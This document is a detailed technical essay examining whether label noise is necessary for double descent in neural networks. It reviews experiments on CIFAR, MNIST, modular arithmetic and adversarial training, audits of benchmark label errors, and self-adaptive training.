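The ResNets on CIFAR-10 are the best test of the weak reading, that noise enlarges the peak, and the results support it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained them at five noise rates and a wide range of widths, with everything else fixed, and measured test error on clean labels. With no added noise, test error levels off around the interpolation threshold and then falls again. With added noise, this plateau becomes a peak, which is more prominent at higher noise rates.

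Without added label noise, test error plateaus at the threshold, though it should keep falling with width if nothing unusual happened there. Something at the threshold therefore cancels the benefit of extra width, and label noise seems to add to this effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause is a few wrong labels already in CIFAR-10 or correct labels that are hard to fit.

### Peaks without added noise

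CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, which leaves 500 images per class instead of 5,000. Test error on CIFAR-100 peaked for both the ResNets and the CNNs without added label noise. For the ResNets, the peak remained even when Nakkiran and colleagues measured each network at the point in training where its test error was lowest. Early stopping usually removes the peak, and this was the only exception they reported. The rival view, that the peak comes from barely fitting hard data, easily explains the contrast with CIFAR-10, because a network at the threshold probably gets much more wrong when it has a tenth as many examples of each class.

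The translation results, from a German–English set of 160,000 sentences and an English–French sample of 200,000, are weaker evidence against the strong reading, that a peak needs wrong labels. They are reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, and a loss can peak where the error rate doesn't. Translation also has a kind of built-in noise, because most sentences have several good translations and even a perfect model can't predict the next word with certainty. A network that fits the one translation in its training set is fitting an arbitrary choice, which acts exactly as label noise does in the regression models of the previous section.

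#### The CIFAR-10 network trained with Adam

The only ordinary training run on CIFAR-10 that gave a peak without added noise used the five-layer CNN, trained with Adam and without augmentation. The appendix cites a plot for this run, but that plot shows SGD with augmentation and 10% noise, so the citation looks like a mistake. Another plot does match, comparing SGD and Adam on this network with clean labels and no augmentation. The paper's list of noise-free peaks omits this case.

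If the entry is right, the same network trained on the same labels gives a peak under Adam but not under SGD, so the labels alone can't determine the shape of the curve. However, the Adam runs were also about three times as long, so the difference may not be due to the optimiser alone.

Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) repeated several of these experiments in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* and got a different result for SGD. The test error of their five-layer CNN and ResNet-18 peaked on CIFAR-10 even without added noise. They used no augmentation, a lower initial learning rate and only 200 epochs. Adding 10% or 20% noise raised the CNN's peak and moved it to larger widths, as in the original experiments. They suspect that wrong labels already in CIFAR-10 caused the peak without added noise. Whatever the cause, it is not safe to assume that standard training on CIFAR-10 produces a peak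 only with added noise.

Their result on handwritten digits best supports the strong reading. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked with 10% or 20% label noise, but without added noise it fell throughout, with only a bend near the threshold. However, MNIST is easy, and a network that can just fit 4,000 clean digits already makes few test errors, so the rival view also predicts no visible peak without added noise.

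#### Adversarial training

A fair test of the two views needs labels that are correct but hard to fit, and adversarial training comes close to providing them. Before each update, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's loss, and the network then trains on the altered image with its original label. The label is still correct, but the network has to classify the image correctly under every small change, which takes much more capacity.

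Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18s this way on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images without label noise. They used ten search steps per image and allowed changes of length up to 0.5 or 1.0. Robust test error, the error on test images altered in the same way, had a prominent peak. With ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error had only a plateau.

This favours the rival view, but the two experiments differ in several other ways. The adversarial runs used half as many images, SGD instead of Adam, and no augmentation, and their results are for robust error rather than ordinary test error. Gu and colleagues found a peak without label noise in ResNets trained with SGD and no augmentation, so some of the difference may not be due to the adversarial images.

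### Why noise moves the peak as well as raising it

In all these experiments the peak stays near the interpolation threshold. More label noise moves both to larger widths, but so do data augmentation and a larger training set, which do not change the share of wrong labels. This shift can cause extra data to raise test loss. Some Transformers of intermediate size had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than when trained on 4,000, because the larger sample had moved the peak to their size.

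Label noise does not move the interpolation threshold in least squares, because the fit must match n numbers exactly and an error in a number does not make it harder to match. Noise can move the threshold for a classifier. A classifier fits a label once it gives the labeled class the highest score, so it needs little extra capacity to fit labels that follow the general rule.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) shows both cases in one solvable model. A linear classifier with d weights learns from n samples. A fraction ε of the samples have random labels, and the rest follow a linear rule. With squared loss, the threshold is at n = d for every ε. With hinge loss, which is zero for any prediction on the correct side by a sufficient margin, the classifier can fit up to α·d samples, where α is 2 if all the labels are random and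 grows as ε^(−1/3) as ε becomes small. With either loss, test error peaks sharply near the threshold.

For Gaussian inputs, it is possible to work out the values in between. The threshold is

α = πt/(1 − ε), where t solves t(π/2 − (1 − ε) arctan t) = 1 − ε.

For 10,000 samples, this gives the following threshold sizes:

| Share of random labels | Weights needed to fit 10,000 samples |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,200 |
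| 10% | about 2,600 |
| 20% | about 3,300 |
| 100% | 5,000 |

The first few random labels move the threshold most. Raising the share of random labels from 1% to 10% more than doubles the size required, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only about a quarter. If deep networks behave similarly, a small number of wrong labels in an otherwise clean dataset could noticeably shift its test error peak.

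Experiments on real networks agree at least in direction. When Gu and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on their 4,000 clean digits, training error approached zero at about 15 hidden units, or 12,000 parameters. The threshold that Belkin and colleagues found for squared loss would be about 40,000 parameters for the same number of digits. Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels redrawn at random. They measured the rise in test error or loss near the threshold by comparing widths 8 and 10 with 20% of the labels redrawn, and widths 10 and 14 with all of them redrawn.

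As label noise increases, the peak in test error gets taller even though it moves to larger widths, where error should be lower because wider networks usually predict better. The extra wrong labels must therefore raise test error more than the extra width lowers it. In the regression models, the increase in test error at the threshold is proportional to the label variance that the features can't explain, and label noise adds directly to that variance.

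### How noise turns a plateau into a peak

Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance separately, which shows how a peak can appear in a test loss curve that had none. They divided CIFAR-10 into separate subsets, trained a network of the same width on each, and measured how much the predictions differed to estimate the variance. Subtracting the variance from the average test loss gave the squared bias. Their main experiments used ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, with squared loss and 25,000 clean images per network. The hump in the variance was small compared with the bias, and test loss kept falling as the networks got wider.

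They then trained the same kind of network on 10,000 images at a time, replacing 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random draws from all ten classes, so up to 18% of the labels were wrong. With noise, the hump in the variance grew and the test loss changed from single to double descent. The variance at each width comes from only five networks, but the change in shape is clear.

Test loss rises where variance grows faster than squared bias shrinks, and it plateaus where the two changes nearly cancel. This would explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found a plateau for ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 but a peak with as little as 5% label noise.

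Yang and colleagues also found a model in which the two curves have simple formulas. It is a linear network with d inputs and p hidden units, whose first layer stays at its random starting values. It learns a noiseless linear function from far more samples than inputs, with a very small ridge penalty. For γ = p/d between 0 and 1,

- squared bias = (1 − γ)²
- variance = γ(1 − γ)
- test loss = 1 − γ.

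The variance peaks at γ = 1/2, but the test loss falls in a straight line. If the variance were three times as large at every width, the test loss would rise from 1 to 1.125 at γ = 1/4 before falling. Label noise can increase variance, and so can a shortage of data. When Yang and colleagues reduced the number of samples to a small fraction of the number of inputs, the test loss rose and then fell, still without label noise.

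The loss function also matters. With cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and 10,000 clean images per network, the test loss of ResNet-34 rose and then fell as width grew. This is another peak on CIFAR-10 without added noise, but it is in test loss rather than test error, and the loss did not fall before the peak.

An experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues also points to variance. They trained five ResNet-18s at each width, each with its own random draw of 15% label noise, and combined the five networks' predictions by vote. Voting reduced test error most near the threshold, so the networks there were making different mistakes. Some of that benefit must come from the separate draws, because an image that is mislabelled for one network usually has the correct label for the other four.

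### Label noise in modular arithmetic

All of these image datasets may contain some wrong labels before anyone adds more. Arithmetic avoids this problem because every correct answer is known. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (May 2026), Liu and Lu trained networks to add, subtract and multiply modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. They usually trained on half of the 12,769 possible input pairs, corrupted a chosen share of the answers using the wrong-classes recipe, and tested on correct answers.

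Their networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units and trained for 200,000 epochs on the full training set at once. With label noise, test error showed double descent under every variation they tried:

- three activation functions, the nonlinear step in each hidden unit
- training on 40%, 50% or 60% of the pairs
- three optimisers (Adam, AdamW and Muon)
- all three arithmetic operations.

They left plain SGD out of the comparison because it learned too slowly. With two of the activation functions, quadratic and GeLU, the networks' accuracy stopped improving at large widths.

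This setting is close to ideal for testing the strong reading, because the zero-noise condition has no label noise at all. But Liu and Lu report noise-free runs only in connection with a method for filtering a trained network's weights, and they don't say whether test error peaked in them. The study shows that double descent under label noise doesn't depend much on the details of training, but it doesn't show whether the peak disappears without noise.

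Liu and Lu also tested a network that could not fit all the wrong labels. It treats its two inputs identically, a natural choice since a + b = b + a. It therefore gives the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so however wide it is, it can't fit random noise that assigns them different wrong answers. Its test accuracy went up and down irregularly with width. When Liu and Lu instead gave both orders of a corrupted pair the same wrong answer, wide networks could fit all the noise, and accuracy improved with size.

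As the networks grew, one that could not fit all its wrong labels behaved worse than one that could. This is hard to reconcile with the noise hypothesis, which would suggest that failing to fit noise helps. Stronger weight decay did help, because it led the network to leave the wrong labels unfitted altogether, whereas without it training kept pushing the network to fit them. Presumably the harm comes from pushing a network to fit wrong labels when it cannot fit them all, as happens at the threshold of an ordinary network.

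### Fitting every wrong label in the second descent

At a noise rate of 15%, 7,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels are wrong. A ResNet-18 just above the threshold and a wider one with k = 64 both fit all 7,500, but the wider network has a much lower test error. The number of wrong labels fitted therefore can't explain the difference.

The amount of memorised noise is also the same, about 54,000 bits by Nikolaou's theorem if each image has one true class. By the same theorem, networks that only come close to zero training error must have stored nearly all of the noise. The amount stored therefore levels off around the threshold, while test error then falls.

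Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the difference with polynomials in an expanded account of their work. They add noise to points from a cubic curve and fit polynomials of increasing degree. When the degree is just high enough for the polynomial to pass through every point, it approximates the cubic very poorly. At degree 1,000, the polynomial that gradient descent finds still passes through every noisy point but stays close to the cubic between them.

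A reader pointed out that this depends on how the polynomials are scaled. With a different, equally natural scaling, the high-degree fit also overfits badly. Nakkiran and colleagues confirmed this but noted that it overfits in a different way. At degree 10,000 the curve is fairly smooth with narrow spikes at the data points, whereas at degree 20 it is wrong nearly everywhere. Narrow spikes add little test error because few test points fall on them. The example shows that extra parameters help only if training finds a good solution among the many that fit the data.

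*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) had suggested something similar two years earlier. On MNIST, the best validation performance required a larger model when the training set contained noise. The proposed explanation is that extra capacity lets a network fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the others. For random labels on CIFAR-10, though, the experiments found no relation between capacity and performance.

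Networks trained on arithmetic allow a more direct check because the weights that encode the rule have a recognisable form, which for modular addition is a regular wave. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit. In networks trained with 80% wrong answers, this raised test accuracy to nearly 100%. The networks had therefore learned the rule, but the weights that fitted the noise were lowering their test accuracy.

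Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, reach a related conclusion for deep image classifiers. They ignore the network's final layer and classify each image by its nearest neighbours in the layer before it. They find that double descent comes from the final layer's disagreement with this simple classifier, not from the simple classifier's own errors. That would mean that a network at the threshold has already learned useful features, and that fitting the training labels mainly harms how the final layer uses them.

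Fitting noise still lowers test accuracy beyond the threshold. Liu and Lu applied a version of their filter to a Transformer that had fitted all its training answers, right and wrong. Afterwards, the model fitted only 37% of the wrong answers, and its test accuracy had risen from 76.8% to 87.8%.

Test loss can fall as networks get wider without the networks learning more about the images. When Cheng and Spiegel made every label random, there was nothing to learn about the images, yet test loss still peaked near the threshold and then fell. The whole peak came from fitting noise, and the loss could only have fallen because the wider networks became less confident in their wrong answers.

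## Peaks on datasets with no added label noise

Peaks appear without added label noise on CIFAR-100 and in a few experiments on CIFAR-10. They would refute the strong reading only if all the original labels were correct, and some are wrong. Gu and colleagues defend the noise hypothesis on these grounds, and suggest that label errors may cause even the slight bend in their MNIST curve. Whether this defence works depends on how many of the original labels are wrong.

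### How many benchmark labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for errors. Their algorithm, confident learning, flags labels that are unlikely given the predictions of a model that was not trained on those examples. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged image, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. The workers confirmed 15 errors among MNIST's 10,000 test images, 54 among CIFAR-10's and 585 among CIFAR-100's.

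These counts are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged images. On ImageNet, the same method found 5.83% of the validation labels wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated the whole set and found about 12% wrong. The undercount looks smaller on CIFAR-10. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 test labels with about 50 human votes per image, and the most common vote differed from the label for 0.8% of images.

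Networks fit training labels, however, and the label-error figures for training sets come from algorithms whose results people did not check. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran confident learning on the original training labels of both CIFAR datasets. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) flagged images whose given label scored about as poorly during training as deliberately wrong labels did.

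| Dataset | Part | Share of labels | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test | 0.15% | Flags confirmed by people | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Test | 0.54% | Flags confirmed by people | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Test | 0.8% | About 50 votes per image | Guo |
| CIFAR-10 | Training | 0.3% | Unchecked flags | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Training | 3.0% | Unchecked flags | Pleiss and colleagues |
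| CIFAR-100 | Test | 5.85% | Flags confirmed by people | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | Training | 4.6% | Unchecked flags | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | Training | 13.0% | Unchecked flags | Pleiss and colleagues |

Unchecked flags can greatly overstate the number of errors. The crowdworkers confirmed only 20% of the flags in the CIFAR-10 test set and 26% in the CIFAR-100 test set. If the flags of Pleiss and colleagues were equally reliable, about 0.6% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and 3.4% in CIFAR-100 would be wrong. These estimates are rough because the two algorithms differ, but they are close to the error rates found in the test sets.

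*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports much larger error rates, but these are for crowdworkers who were paid to relabel the CIFAR training images. The study takes the official labels as true, so it doesn't measure errors in them. On CIFAR-10, single workers disagreed with the official label for about 18% of images, and the majority of three disagreed for 9%. On CIFAR-100, where each image had one worker, the figure was 40%.

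### Whether so few errors could cause a peak

On CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues report a peak with as little as 5% added label noise, or 2,500 wrong labels. They tested no rate between 0% and 5%, so a lower rate might also produce a peak. If the training labels are about as good as the test labels, the original training set has 270 to 400 wrong labels. In the regression models, label noise adds to the error at the threshold in proportion to its variance. On that basis, the original wrong labels would add only a ninth to a sixth as much error as 5% added noise.

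The defence is weaker still on MNIST. A sample of 4,000 digits would contain about six wrong labels, while the lowest noise setting at which Gu and colleagues found a peak made about 360 labels wrong. The peak in Belkin and colleagues' random-feature experiment is harder to attribute to wrong labels, because the error rose to chance level on 10,000 digits, of which about 15 would be mislabelled. With ten outputs, one per class, a wrong label changes two target values by 1 each. An error rate of 0.15% therefore adds 0.003 per digit to the mean squared error, while the total variance of the targets is 0.9. If the features leave even 0.5% of that variance unexplained, they add more error than the wrong labels do.

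CIFAR-100's audited label error rate of 5.85% exceeds the 5% label noise that gave a peak on CIFAR-10, and the true rate could be twice as high if the audit missed as large a share of errors as it did on ImageNet. Label noise could well have contributed to the CIFAR-100 peak, which *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) also found without corrupting labels. The peak is therefore poor evidence against the strong reading.

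Existing label errors probably don't fully explain these peaks, though. Pleiss and colleagues' ResNet-32 misclassified 33.0% of the CIFAR-100 test images and 8.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Even if every label error found by audits counted as one of the network's mistakes, label errors would explain at most 18% of its mistakes on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CIFAR-10. Most images whose labels a network can't predict are labelled correctly, and a network at the threshold has to memorise many images like these.

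Memorising a difficult but correct label may do less harm than memorising a wrong one. When Pleiss and colleagues removed the 13% of the CIFAR-100 training set that their method flagged, test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. Removing images at random always raised it, and removing more images from their ranking, beyond the flagged ones, also gave worse results. This suggests that the remaining hard images were useful. But they used one network size, so the result may not hold at the interpolation threshold. They suggested testing whether their method reduces double descent on naturally noisy datasets. A width sweep on CIFAR-100 with the flagged images removed would help test this, though some of those images are difficult rather than mislabelled.

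Comparing datasets doesn't help much either, because label errors and difficulty rise together. MNIST, the easiest of the three, has the fewest errors, and CIFAR-100, the hardest, has the most. The same is true within a dataset. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet validation images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, compared with 11.1% of all images. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, observed that validation loss rose late in training on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to ImageNet's label noise, but ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes.

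#### Ambiguous images

Defenders of the label-noise explanation can also point to images with no clear class. Of the 54 errors that crowdworkers confirmed in CIFAR-10, a majority preferred the algorithm's alternative label in only 18 cases, and no answer won a majority in 32. Wei and colleagues note that some CIFAR-100 images fit several classes. The label for such an image is partly arbitrary, and fitting it can do the same harm as fitting noise.

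Human votes on CIFAR-10's test images give a rough measure of how arbitrary the labels are. Li and colleagues picked one annotator's answer at random for each image, and 5.1% of these answers differed from the official label. The official labels are evidently less arbitrary than these single answers, since they match the most common vote for 99.2% of images. If they were equally arbitrary, CIFAR-10 would already have as much noise as the lowest added rate that gave a peak.

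Counting ambiguity as label noise also makes the noise hypothesis less distinct from the view that hard data cause the peak, because ambiguity is one of the main reasons an image is hard to classify.

### Labels that are wrong by a fixed rule

Nakkiran and colleagues have a reply that does not depend on counting errors. Their thought experiment, in which an intricate but fixed rule corrupts the labels, can be made concrete with cryptography:

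1. Number the ten classes 0 to 9. A cryptographic function takes an image and a secret key and produces a shift, which is zero for 85% of images and otherwise a number from 1 to 9.
2. The label is the class number plus the shift, modulo 10. The same rule labels the training and test images.
3. Anyone with the key can predict every label without error, but training can't discover the key, so a network has to memorise the shifted labels.

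The claim that the peak would be the same as with 15% random noise is very plausible. Software normally draws the "random" corruptions from a pseudorandom number generator, and Nakkiran and colleagues kept them fixed throughout training. So the usual experiment already uses a fixed rule that the network can't learn. A rule based on the image's pixels would differ mainly in that it also determines the test labels. This change rescales the curve without removing the peak, according to the formula for noisy test labels.

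The argument assumes that no network in the sweep learns any part of the rule. If the widest networks learned some of it, that learning would explain part of the second descent. The assumption is reasonable for cryptographic functions, which are designed to make such learning infeasible, but it might not hold for a rule that is merely complicated.

"Misspecification" is also a slightly misleading name for the cause. A circuit of moderate size can compute a cryptographic function, so a large enough network could in principle represent the whole rule, but SGD won't find it. The relevant gap is therefore between the labels and what training can learn, which is broader than the gap between the labels and what the model can express.

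A larger problem is that the shifted labels are still wrong. To rebut the claim that wrong labels cause the peak, an experiment needs exceptions to the pattern that are correctly labelled. For example, a whale is a mammal that looks like a fish, so to a network that classifies animals by shape, the correct label "mammal" is as much of an exception as a wrong label on a shark. If 15% of a dataset consisted of such exceptions, and the network had to memorise each one separately, training should go exactly as it does with 15% label noise, even though every label would be correct.

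So the strong reading can't be true of every possible dataset. But natural exceptions are rarely as isolated as those in the thought experiment. Whales, for example, look like other whales, so fitting one helps with the next. The thought experiment doesn't show how many labels in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 are correct but behave like noise, and therefore how much of an actual peak they explain.

### Adversarial training and implicit label noise

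Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in robust error in adversarial training, where each altered image keeps its original label. The peak therefore seems to occur with correct labels, but Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) dispute that these labels are correct in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They argue that altering a cat image, for example, moves it towards another class, which changes the probabilities of its possible labels while its given label stays the same. They call this mismatch implicit label noise.

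In their formal version, each image has a true probability for every class. The share of wrong labels in a training set is at least the average distance between these probabilities and those from which the given labels come, apart from a sampling error. For alterations of size ε that follow the gradient of an ideal classifier, they prove that with high probability

noise rate ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(m/L) − (ε²/4)M − sampling error.

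Here q is the average true probability of the given label on the unaltered images. L limits how fast that probability can change near an image, and m and M are its smallest and largest curvatures. The proof assumes that m is positive and that the original dataset has no label errors.

Because of the factor 1 − q, the theorem guarantees implicit noise only when some of the original images are somewhat ambiguous. If every original image clearly belongs to its class, q is 1 and the lower bound is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any noise.

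Dong and colleagues also give an example in which the alteration lowers the true probability of the given class from 100% to 90% on a set of identical images. They count this as at least 10% label noise. But the images all keep the same label, which is still the most likely one, so a network can fit them without memorising anything. Random noise would instead give a tenth of them other labels. Implicit noise becomes hard to fit only when altered cats and altered dogs look alike but keep different labels. Nakkiran and colleagues would probably call that hard data, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

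#### Experiments on implicit noise

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Dong and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran ordinary training on the altered images. When the alterations were large, test error rose markedly during training. It didn't rise when they trained on the unaltered images. As a control, they instead added Gaussian noise strong enough to make test error about as high as the adversarial alterations did, and test error still didn't rise during training.

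This is some of the better evidence for the noise hypothesis, since it compares two training sets that are about equally hard to generalise from, and only the one with doubtful labels led to overfitting. However, the rival view is about networks that can barely fit their data, and two sets with equal test error may not be equally hard to fit. Random pixel noise makes each image distinctive, which may make its label easier to memorise.

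They found that overfitting disappeared when the alterations were small, or when they trained only on images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently. Both changes reduce implicit noise, but they also make the data easier. They also replaced the labels with a mixture of the original labels and the predictions of an earlier adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, the drop in robust accuracy between the best point in training and the end shrank from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25. This fits their account well, though softer targets are also easier to fit.

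All these peaks occur over training time at a fixed network size, so they don't directly explain the peak over width. Dong and colleagues do report that robust error fell again after about 1,000 epochs in a large network, fell and then rose in a medium one, and only fell in a small one. They note that double descent over training time often needs substantial label noise, so its appearance here may be a sign of label noise. Added noise may not always be necessary, since *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) reports a faint peak over training time for a convolutional network on the original CIFAR-10 labels.

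Theory doesn't settle the dispute either. For linear regression, *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives double descent in ordinary test error under adversarial training, with a threshold that moves as the adversarial alterations get stronger. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) argues in its title against the need for implicit noise.

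### Varying difficulty with the noise held at zero

A clean test needs a task whose labels are correct by construction, such as arithmetic or imitating a fixed network. The experimenter would make the task harder in steps, for example by training on fewer of the possible sums, while keeping every label correct. At each step, they would train networks of different widths, long enough for the wider ones to fit every training example. On the strong reading, that double descent requires label noise, test error should never peak. On the rival view, a peak should appear once the task is hard enough, and grow as the network at the interpolation threshold gets more unseen examples wrong.

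A matching series would keep an easy task and corrupt some of its labels, with each noise rate set to put the interpolation threshold at the same width as in one of the harder, noise-free tasks. Comparing the peak heights would then show whether wrong labels raise test error more than correct labels that take as much capacity to fit.

In regression, the missing-features model already gives the result of the first series. With 100 samples, 95 features and no noise, the error is 3.4 if the true function uses 110 features and 22.4 if it uses 1,000. Wen and colleagues come close to this result for classifiers. They drew points from two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and trained linear classifiers on them with many combinations of sample size and number of parameters. Fitting every training point did no harm without noise, but when 40% of the labels were flipped, it raised the error on new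 points if there were only moderately more parameters than samples.

They also prove a version of this for a fixed ratio r > 1 of parameters to samples. Without noise, the classifier's error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If a share ρ of the labels is flipped, the error stays above a positive constant that depends on ρ and r, however large the sample.

This shows that label noise can be what makes interpolation harmful, but the task was easy. In the simulations, the centres of the two clouds were 80 standard deviations apart, so a classifier that used the true centres would almost never make a mistake. The theorem also requires well-separated clouds. Both views predict little or no peak without label noise when the task is this easy. Wen and colleagues mention a proof by Cao and others that overfitting can be harmful without label noise under a different data distribution, which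 suggests that Wen and colleagues' result depends on the easy task.

Someone could make the missing comparison by training the arithmetic networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* on correct answers only and reducing the share of sums in the training set step by step.

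## The single-descent curve of self-adaptive training

The best-known evidence for the noise hypothesis comes from an experiment that varied the training method instead of the labels. When Huang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, test error peaked under standard training but fell throughout under self-adaptive training.

Wrong labels are hard to fit, so under both views the peak should be smaller when a method does not fit them. Self-adaptive training also does not fit many hard images with correct labels, which further weakens the support for the noise hypothesis.

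### How the method replaces labels

Early in training, a network's predictions can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 40% of the labels at random from all ten classes, which leaves 64% of them correct. With standard training, the network at its best predicted the true class for about 80% of the training images. Later it fitted the wrong labels and lost this advantage.

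Self-adaptive training uses the early predictions to correct the labels before the network has memorised them:

1. Each training image has a target t, a list of K probabilities. At the start, the target is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class.
2. For the first E epochs the targets stay fixed, so this phase is standard training.
3. In every later epoch, the target moves part of the way towards the network's current prediction p, by the rule t ← αt + (1 − α)p.
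4. Each image has a weight w, equal to the largest entry of its target. The network minimises the weighted average cross-entropy between targets and predictions, −(1/Σw) Σ w Σ t log p, where the last sum runs over the classes.

The default settings are E = 60 and α = 0.9.

Suppose a picture of a ship is labelled "frog", and from epoch 61 on the network steadily assigns "ship" a probability of 0.90 and "frog" 0.05. After k updates, the target for "ship" is 0.90(1 − 0.9^k) and the target for "frog" is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^k. The target for "ship" overtakes the target for "frog" at the eighth update, when "ship" rises from 0.47 to 0.51 and "frog" falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The image's weight drops from 1 to about 0.50 around this point, then rises towards 0.90.

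In practice, the network's prediction would not stay constant, because the loss keeps pushing it towards "frog" until the target switches away from that label. If the network memorises "frog" first, the target never switches. The correction therefore has to start after the network has learned something useful and before it has fitted the wrong labels.

Huang and colleagues considered a simpler rule, t = αy + (1 − α)p, where y is the given label. With α = 0.9, this rule cannot put more than 0.1 on the true class of a mislabelled image. The running average has no such limit because its small updates accumulate. One of their conference reviewers worried that no weight could fall below 0.9 when α = 0.9. That is true of the simpler rule but not of the running average, as the ship example shows.

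If the network's prediction stays the same, the target converges to it. The label therefore changes whenever the network gives another class a higher probability, even slightly (with a lead of 0.1, the change takes 23 updates). This happens whether or not the given label was correct, so if the network keeps classifying a correctly labelled ship as a car, the ship ends up with the label "car".

### How many labels it recovers

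Huang and colleagues report that after training with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, the largest entry of the target matched the true class for 94.6% of the images. The share of wrong labels had fallen from 36% to 5.4%. On ImageNet, where a 40% redraw leaves about 60% of the labels correct, the share of correct labels after training was 81.1%.

The errors that remain seem to come from classes that the network itself confuses. Random redrawing labels 4% of the cats "dog". After self-adaptive training, 6% of the cats were labeled "dog" and 5% of the dogs were labeled "cat", so the method must have given some animals a wrong label that they didn't have before. Cars and ships, which are easier to tell apart from other classes, ended up with the right label 98% of the time.

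Huang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a ResNet-34, with early stopping for comparison. The noise rate is the share of labels that were redrawn.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training | 92.64 | 78.58 | 71.38 | 38.72 |
| Without the weights | 92.49 | 78.10 | 69.52 | 36.78 |
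| Without the running average | 72.00 | 28.17 | 50.93 | 11.57 |
| Standard training, stopped early | 81.82 | 60.99 | 48.60 | 17.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the labels. The weights add less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and about two points on CIFAR-100.

Self-adaptive training also works with more realistic label errors. In a 2021 expanded version of the paper, Huang and colleagues swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. At a 40% noise rate on CIFAR-10, self-adaptive training reached 90.45% accuracy, compared with 79.33% for early stopping.

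### The width experiment

To plot the error-capacity curve, Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths, up to the standard width of 64. They used the same Adam settings, data augmentation and 4,000 epochs as Nakkiran and colleagues, and measured test error on clean labels.

The code that Huang and colleagues released shows that they added label noise by redrawing 16.67% of the labels from all ten classes, which left 15% wrong, as in the original experiment.

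Standard training gave clear double descent. With self-adaptive training, test error fell as width increased across the whole range, and at most widths it was much lower than with standard training. Standard training did better for the smallest networks, which Huang and colleagues say happens only in some extreme cases where the network is ten times smaller than the ordinary ResNet-18. That is a width of about 20 if they mean ten times fewer parameters, since the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, or about 6 if they mean a tenth of the width.

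Their explanation for the exception is plausible. A very small network underfits the data and often predicts the wrong class, so replacing labels with its predictions makes the training set worse.

Bad corrections may also affect the shape of the curve, because they add test error in narrow networks and add less as the networks get wider. This decline could hide a small hump in test error, just as falling bias can hide a hump in variance. It seems less likely to hide a peak as clear as the one under standard training.

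### Settings that changed with the width

An error-capacity curve should hold the training procedure fixed, but the self-adaptive curve doesn't quite do so. Huang and colleagues used E = 40 and α = 0.9 at width 64 and adjusted both for other widths. With r = 64/width, the rule was

E = 40r and α = 0.9^(1/r).

Narrow networks therefore trained on the given labels for much longer, and their targets then changed more slowly. The last two columns below show the mislabelled ship under these settings, with the same steady prediction as before.

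| Width | E (epochs with fixed labels) | α | Updates until the target changes sides | Epoch of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40 | 0.900 | 8 | 48 |
| 32 | 80 | 0.949 | 15 | 95 |
| 16 | 160 | 0.974 | 30 | 190 |
| 10 | 256 | 0.984 | 48 | 304 |
| 4 | 640 | 0.993 | 119 | 759 |
| 1 | 2,560 | 0.998 | 473 | 3,033 |

Such a rule is sensible. According to the expanded version by Huang and colleagues, the best E should depend on when overfitting starts. A narrow network probably starts memorising wrong labels later. The rule also changes smoothly with width, so it is unlikely to have removed a peak at one particular width.

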